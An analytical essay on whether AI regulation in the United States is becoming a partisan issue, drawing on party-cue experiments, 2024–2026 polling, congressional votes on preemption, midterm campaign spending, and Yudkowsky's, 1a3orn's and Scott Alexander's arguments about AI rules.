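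His result isn't universal. In a 2009 experiment on military intervention in South Korea, Adam Berinsky told some of 4,019 American adults that both parties opposed intervention and others that both supported it. Support was 12 to 22 percentage points higher among those told that both parties supported it. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties moved support by only 5 to 12 points. How much party matters relative to content depends heavily on how much the experimenter changes the content, and no common unit exists for comparing a party's endorsement with a number of casualties.

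Berinsky, Ben Tappin and David Rand later tested more directly whether party loyalty keeps people from being persuaded by opposing arguments. In "Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues" (2023), they gave 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions often changed opinions more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive to participants who knew their leader disagreed as to those who weren't told.

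Suppose, for example, that 50% of a party's supporters favour a safety rule, a good argument alone raises this to 55%, and the leader's opposition alone lowers it to 40%. If people reject every argument that seems to help the enemy, support among those who hear both should stay at 40%. Tappin and colleagues' finding implies about 45%. The leader has the larger effect, but the argument still raises support, and a better argument or a second one could raise it more. This finding is the strongest evidence against taking "arguments as soldiers" literally, at least for arguments that people read privately in a survey, where they have less to lose by conceding a point than they would in front of friends.

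Experimenters may also have exaggerated the influence of party cues in ordinary life. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, used cues from real news coverage and found that most people barely changed their views on policy. In two survey experiments, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that when the parties were far apart, people gave more weight to party endorsements and less to the substance, and became more confident in the resulting opinions.

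According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, while encouraging people to think more about politics had no measurable effect. If that holds up, a blogger who wants less partisan readers would do better to tell them how many people a rule would save than to warn them about bias.

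### Following a party as a shortcut

Cohen's students may have been reasonable to follow their party, because a party's position can be evidence about a policy. A liberal who reads that 95% of House Democrats support a stingy-looking welfare plan might reasonably suspect that the newspaper left something out. The lawmakers have presumably read the bill, and they share more of the student's values than their opponents do. Even the students who imagined menial jobs may have been making a fair guess based on who supported the programme.

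A study of votes on regulation gives this defence some support. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing measures to reform car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls, and reported in 1994 that many who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position had voted much like the well informed. This was a survey, not an experiment, so voters who knew the industry's position may have differed in other ways. But the shortcut is plausible, since an insurer's view of a limit on insurance prices is a good clue to what the limit would do.

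A party's position is a less reliable clue. It helps voters judge a policy if the party would have taken a different position on a worse one. If the party opposes a rule only because its rival proposed it, voters learn nothing about the rule from that opposition. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on American views of immigration, quotes Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa's view that cues from political leaders can be "an efficient shortcut", but that it is unclear how well they replace real knowledge.

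People who know they are using a shortcut can check it now and then. Cohen's students mostly denied using one, which makes checking less likely. Two experiments by Ma and Miles (2025) on an imaginary trade agreement are more hopeful. When people learned that their own party opposed the deal, or that the other party supported it, they supported it less but were also more likely to look for further information.

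### Party labels on AI rules

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly attached a party's or leader's endorsement to a proposed rule for AI. The closest work is on other questions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how 2,142 Americans reacted to favourable and unfavourable accounts of AI's effects on the environment. A registered experiment called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is designed to make people think about AI in terms of their economic or cultural identity. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes party differences over the moderation of AI output in Germany and the United States partly to party cues, but it is a survey, and supporters of different parties may simply want different things.

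The missing experiment on AI rules would be easy to run. Researchers could describe a strict rule to some people and a weak one to others, and vary which party they say supports it, as Cohen did with welfare. The strict rule could require outside safety tests before a model's release, and the weak one could only ask companies to publish a plan. Cohen expected party labels to have the most effect when a policy's merits are unclear, and AI rules are new and technical enough for that to apply. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad support from both parties for early AI policy and attributed it partly to the lack of established party cues. Labels could therefore have a large effect once the parties take sides. That is a guess based on studies of welfare and trade, though, and people who already use AI at work may have firmer opinions about it than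 Cohen's students had about an invented welfare plan.

### Loyalties formed over years

All the party-label experiments start with people who already have a party. The experimenter shows some of them a label, hides it from the rest, and compares their answers a few minutes later. This measures the effect of one more piece of information, which can understate or overstate the effect of party loyalty. If voters already know where their party stands on guns, telling them again will change little, even if they got their opinion from the party twenty years ago. An invented policy can make loyalty seem more influential than it is, because the label may be almost all the participants have to go on. The political scientist Alexander Coppock draws this distinction in the title of a short article, *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (2025).

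Some people choose a party because they already agree with it, so comparing lifelong Blues with lifelong Greens doesn't show whether loyalty shaped their views. Ideally, researchers would assign people to parties at random and see whether their views changed. Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and Ebonya Washington ran a modest version of this experiment, reported in *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs* (2010). Before Connecticut's presidential primary in February 2008, they wrote to a random selection of voters who weren't registered with a party, reminding them that only registered party members could take part. By June, the voters who got the letter were more likely to identify with a party than those who didn't. Their voting intentions and opinions of leading politicians had also shifted towards the party they already favoured.

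This is better evidence than any label experiment that belonging to a party changes how people see politics. But Gerber and colleagues reported changes in views of candidates and politicians, after about four months, among people who already leaned towards a party. Nobody has shown in the same way that years in a party change what people believe about the costs of regulation.

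## Polls, votes and campaigns: is AI regulation becoming a team question?

If AI regulation were turning into a Blue and Green question in the United States, supporters of the two parties would increasingly disagree about it in polls, and members of Congress would vote with their parties. People's opinions on AI would also start to correlate with their opinions on unrelated subjects, as views on the sky did with views on divorce in Yudkowsky's Fable. The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed. In the 2026 polls, support for regulation is about 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, but majorities of both want more of it. Politicians look more divided than voters, although some of the AI industry's loudest critics are Republicans.

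### What supporters of each party want

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that majorities of both parties said "not far enough". *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) gives answers from two surveys that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In September 2026 the pollster AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) broke the answers down by party.

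| Answer and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government won't go far enough in regulating AI (2024) | 64% | 55% | 9 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Feb–Mar 2026) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast (Sept 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Because the 2024 and Annenberg polls asked different questions, they don't establish that the gap more than doubled in two years. The 2024 question was about the future and was asked while Joe Biden was president. The Annenberg question was about what the government had already done, with Donald Trump in office, so a Democrat who answered "too little" may partly have been expressing disapproval of Trump. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the gap narrowed by two points, which is well within sampling error, and Republicans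 became slightly more supportive of regulation.

Regulation stays popular when pollsters mention a drawback. In spring 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said yes. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from April 2026, covers a harder trade-off between stricter rules and the risk of losing the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

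Party loyalty is much easier to see when the question is about who does the regulating. According to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats in 2024 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, making Democrats the more skeptical party. The obvious explanation is the change of president. The shift could be reasonable rather than biased, since a regulator's competence depends on who runs it. But the parties also diverged on AI companies. They were one point apart in 2024, and two years later 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies.

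In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Anderson and Bishop found in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) that the parties were level by June 2025. A settled difference in values would not have shifted that fast, so whatever divides the parties on AI is probably recent and could still change.

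Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a harder test from spring 2026, which asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight.

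The best evidence that AI regulation is not simply a team question comes from data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to building one nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Opposition grew at least as fast among Republicans as among Democrats, even though Trump was resisting calls to slow AI down.

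### Old quarrels attached to a new subject

In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm, and Republicans on competing with countries such as China. The Annenberg surveys show the same pattern. Democrats were 21 points more likely to expect AI to harm the environment, but 57% of each party were hopeful about medical research.

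In a May 2026 poll for Fox News, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. More Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States to do so.

Some of this bundling is reasonable. Someone who worries about carbon emissions has a good reason to worry about data centres, whichever party they support. The bundling resembles Yudkowsky's underground society only when the issues are unrelated, for example if people's views on carbon emissions came to predict their views on whether companies should test models for dangerous behaviour. Polls on testing don't show much of that so far. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favoured a formal review before companies release their most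 advanced models, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The institute's advocacy is a reason for some suspicion of the totals, though less of the gap between the parties.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic votes. It included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The bill was mostly about taxes and health spending, so the vote doesn't show how the parties divide on AI regulation. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

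Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium, but Blackburn then changed her mind. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause, with even Cruz in favor. The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, because those who liked the moratorium had little to gain by defending it once the deal had collapsed. A letter that 17 Republican governors had sent against the moratorium a few days earlier is better evidence of Republican opposition, since they were opposing part of their own president's bill while it could still pass.

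Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, came back within months, when Republican leaders in the House tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Preemption has looked more like a Republican cause since then, especially as Democrats run California and New York, the first states to pass safety laws for the most advanced ("frontier") models. But Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed it. Conservatives can disagree about preemption for reasons other than party loyalty, since some may object to federal control of the states and others to fifty sets of rules for one industry.

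The sponsors of federal bills lean more clearly Democratic. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Two are from Democrats, Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff, and the third is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even the two Democrats differ widely, since Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards. Sponsorship was less one-sided in 2025, when the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal jointly proposed compulsory federal testing. Politicians risk little by sponsoring a bill, though, so a recorded vote on one of these would be far more informative.

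### Money in the midterms

The biggest AI campaign groups of 2026 disagreed about regulation, but each backed both Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with over $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It set up one affiliate to support Democrats and another for Republicans. Its main rival, Public First, did the same under two former congressmen, one from each party, and received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's AI safety law.

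Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026), Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. Win rates are weak evidence of influence, because any group that happened to back more Democrats would have had a higher win rate that year. The law firm WilmerHale, in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters would have had a much stronger party cue if only one party had complained about AI.

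The real camps may therefore be people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, a senior official under Obama and Biden, both signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. On the other side, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 before signing a milder one a year later.

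AI regulation could become a matter of team loyalty even if it doesn't divide Democrats from Republicans. The factions in Yudkowsky's Fable formed over the colour of the sky and adopted their tax policies later. People who argue about AI for a living could likewise form their own teams, and Yudkowsky would be on one of them.

### From "name one regulation" to a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky came late to supporting AI regulation. In 2003 he challenged its supporters to name one enforceable rule, and Bill Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations a second, should have human happiness as its only initial goal. Only a government project might be allowed to build such machines. Powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres, and treaties would set up an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy.

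The rule is now outdated, since a single high-end AI chip runs at about that speed. Yudkowsky later used Hibbard's idea as an example of a goal that could lead a machine to fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard's enforcement plan is much more relevant today, because Yudkowsky eventually proposed something similar.

In 2016, Yudkowsky told Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he couldn't see any law delaying AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine in 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries that join the agreement must "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

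Yudkowsky defends the idea most fully in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 April 2026, three days after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of the essay explains why individual violence would not stop AI. Yudkowsky wants governments to gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. This proposal answers his own 2003 challenge reasonably well. It also answers his 2016 objection, since ordinary computers are everywhere but these chips are expensive and few companies can make them.

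Yudkowsky's reasoning is closer to the case-by-case judgement he recommended in 2007 than to a libertarian's change of teams. He still thinks that, by strong default, a product which endangers only willing, informed customers is a matter between them and the company. If a product can harm bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he would leave the law to cities or countries. He wants a treaty only for products that can kill people on the other side of the planet, and he puts superintelligence in that class. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked what he thought, he told them that a machine in another country could kill them just as easily, whereas a loyal member of the anti-AI team would have welcomed the ban.

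He also states some of the treaty's downsides. He calls it an invocation of force and discusses whether North Korea might retaliate with nuclear weapons if other countries bombed its data centre, though he thinks it wouldn't.

Yudkowsky's case for a halt depends almost entirely on his estimate of the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long halt delayed new medicines and led to 100 million deaths. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the halt would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is vastly greater than that, so no plausible harm from a halt would change his mind. Someone who thinks the danger is one in a thousand can use the same method and reject the treaty. A reviewer for Lawfare wrote that the central thesis of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,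 "remains unproven", because the risk depends on open questions. That disagreement is about a prediction, which is what Yudkowsky said in his 2007 post people should argue about.

The essay is less faithful to the 2007 post when Yudkowsky turns to his opponents. He mocks people who reason that a belief in extinction might be used to justify violence, and therefore must be false. If anyone does reason like that, they are making the mistake described in the 2007 post in reverse, by rejecting a prediction because they dislike what might follow from it. But he also says that opponents of AI regulation *want* any danger of extinction to have unacceptable consequences, and he attributes their confusion to political convenience. He may be right about some of them, and he has reason to be annoyed, since people have falsely quoted him as calling for "nuking datacenters". But as a general account of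 why people oppose regulation, this leaves out everyone who has examined his argument and judged the danger to be smaller than he does.

### Two writers who counted the costs

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the LessWrong user 1a3orn follows the advice of the 2007 post almost literally, warning that AI policy debates, like others, should not appear one-sided. 1a3orn tells four short stories about rules that backfire. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to stop looking for them and work only on satisfying a regulator. The model breaks the regulator's out-of-date rules because it is bad at recognising tattooed faces. In another, a regulator approves huge computing jobs for defence contractors and rejects a harmless safety experiment. In the third, the United States bans advanced AI, and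 the research moves to less careful countries. In the last, licensing eliminates freely available models and leaves the market to a few giant firms.

1a3orn doesn't estimate how likely any of these stories is, and says that some exclude each other. They are still more useful than a general complaint about regulators, because supporters can answer them one at a time. Yudkowsky's treaty directly tries to deal with the ban that drives research abroad, but it does not address the story about the researcher with the tattooed faces.

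Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes the other side in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to track AI chips and limit AI development together. He compares its rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require registered factories, inspections and a great deal of annoying paperwork. He also acknowledges drawbacks. Chip-making would go from an industry with average regulation to one of the most heavily regulated, and governments might have to tax ordinary computers for a while. After 2030 the big companies could no longer train new models for anyone to download, which he considers a real loss of freedom. He also worries, much as 1a3orn did, that a less idealistic government would adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop the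 rest.

In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced chip rules that required makers to check up on their customers, and on their customers' customers. As far as Alexander knows, none of the people who called Plan A dystopian commented on these rules. This resembles Cohen's experiments with party labels, in that the critics may have been judging the sponsor rather than the rule. They may also never have heard of the January rules, which got little publicity, and Alexander thinks ambitious plans attract more suspicion than dull ones. He closes by asking opponents to name the particular downsides they fear. Yudkowsky asked for something similar in 2003, though Alexander directs his request at the opponents.

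### Whether to join party politics

Advocates of AI safety disagree about how involved to get in electoral politics. Nine days after Yudkowsky's essay, Kuperman (2026) argued on LessWrong in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that a law like the one Yudkowsky wants will never pass unless politicians fear losing their seats over it. Popularity is not enough, since marijuana remains illegal under federal law even though most Americans have favoured legalising it since 2013. Kuperman wanted the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz to run for president.

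Commenters were sceptical. One asked who Kuperman was arguing against, since people on the forum were already raising money for candidates and lobbying politicians. Another compared a 10% chance of persuading whoever wins with a 1% chance of electing an ally, and preferred persuasion. Kuperman answered that persuasion and campaigning don't compete, because politicians will only listen once they see that voters care. He is probably right that a campaign can help persuasion, but one inside a single party can also hurt it. If safety rules became a Democratic cause, many Republicans would have a new reason to oppose them, and a bill from the new Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature.

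Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reported that the campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, speaking openly about extinction, and that 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation. Signing a statement is much easier than voting for a costly law, so this support shows little more than that lawmakers will listen.

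Others want a mass movement. In *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026), the founder of Sapiens First complains that Trump and Democrats like Newsom have both wavered, and wants mainstream reformers to work with grassroots activists. The movement is still far from a mass one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men.

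Neighbours angry about a data centre are the obvious recruits, and they come from both parties. But they mostly care about electricity bills and water, and Yudkowsky and Soares object to recruiting them on those grounds. They argue in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on their book's website, that people who hide their main worry behind jobs or water use are being dishonest, and that listeners tend to notice. Recruiting neighbours this way also has a practical problem, because a town that defeats a data centre has got what it wanted, while the company can build somewhere else.
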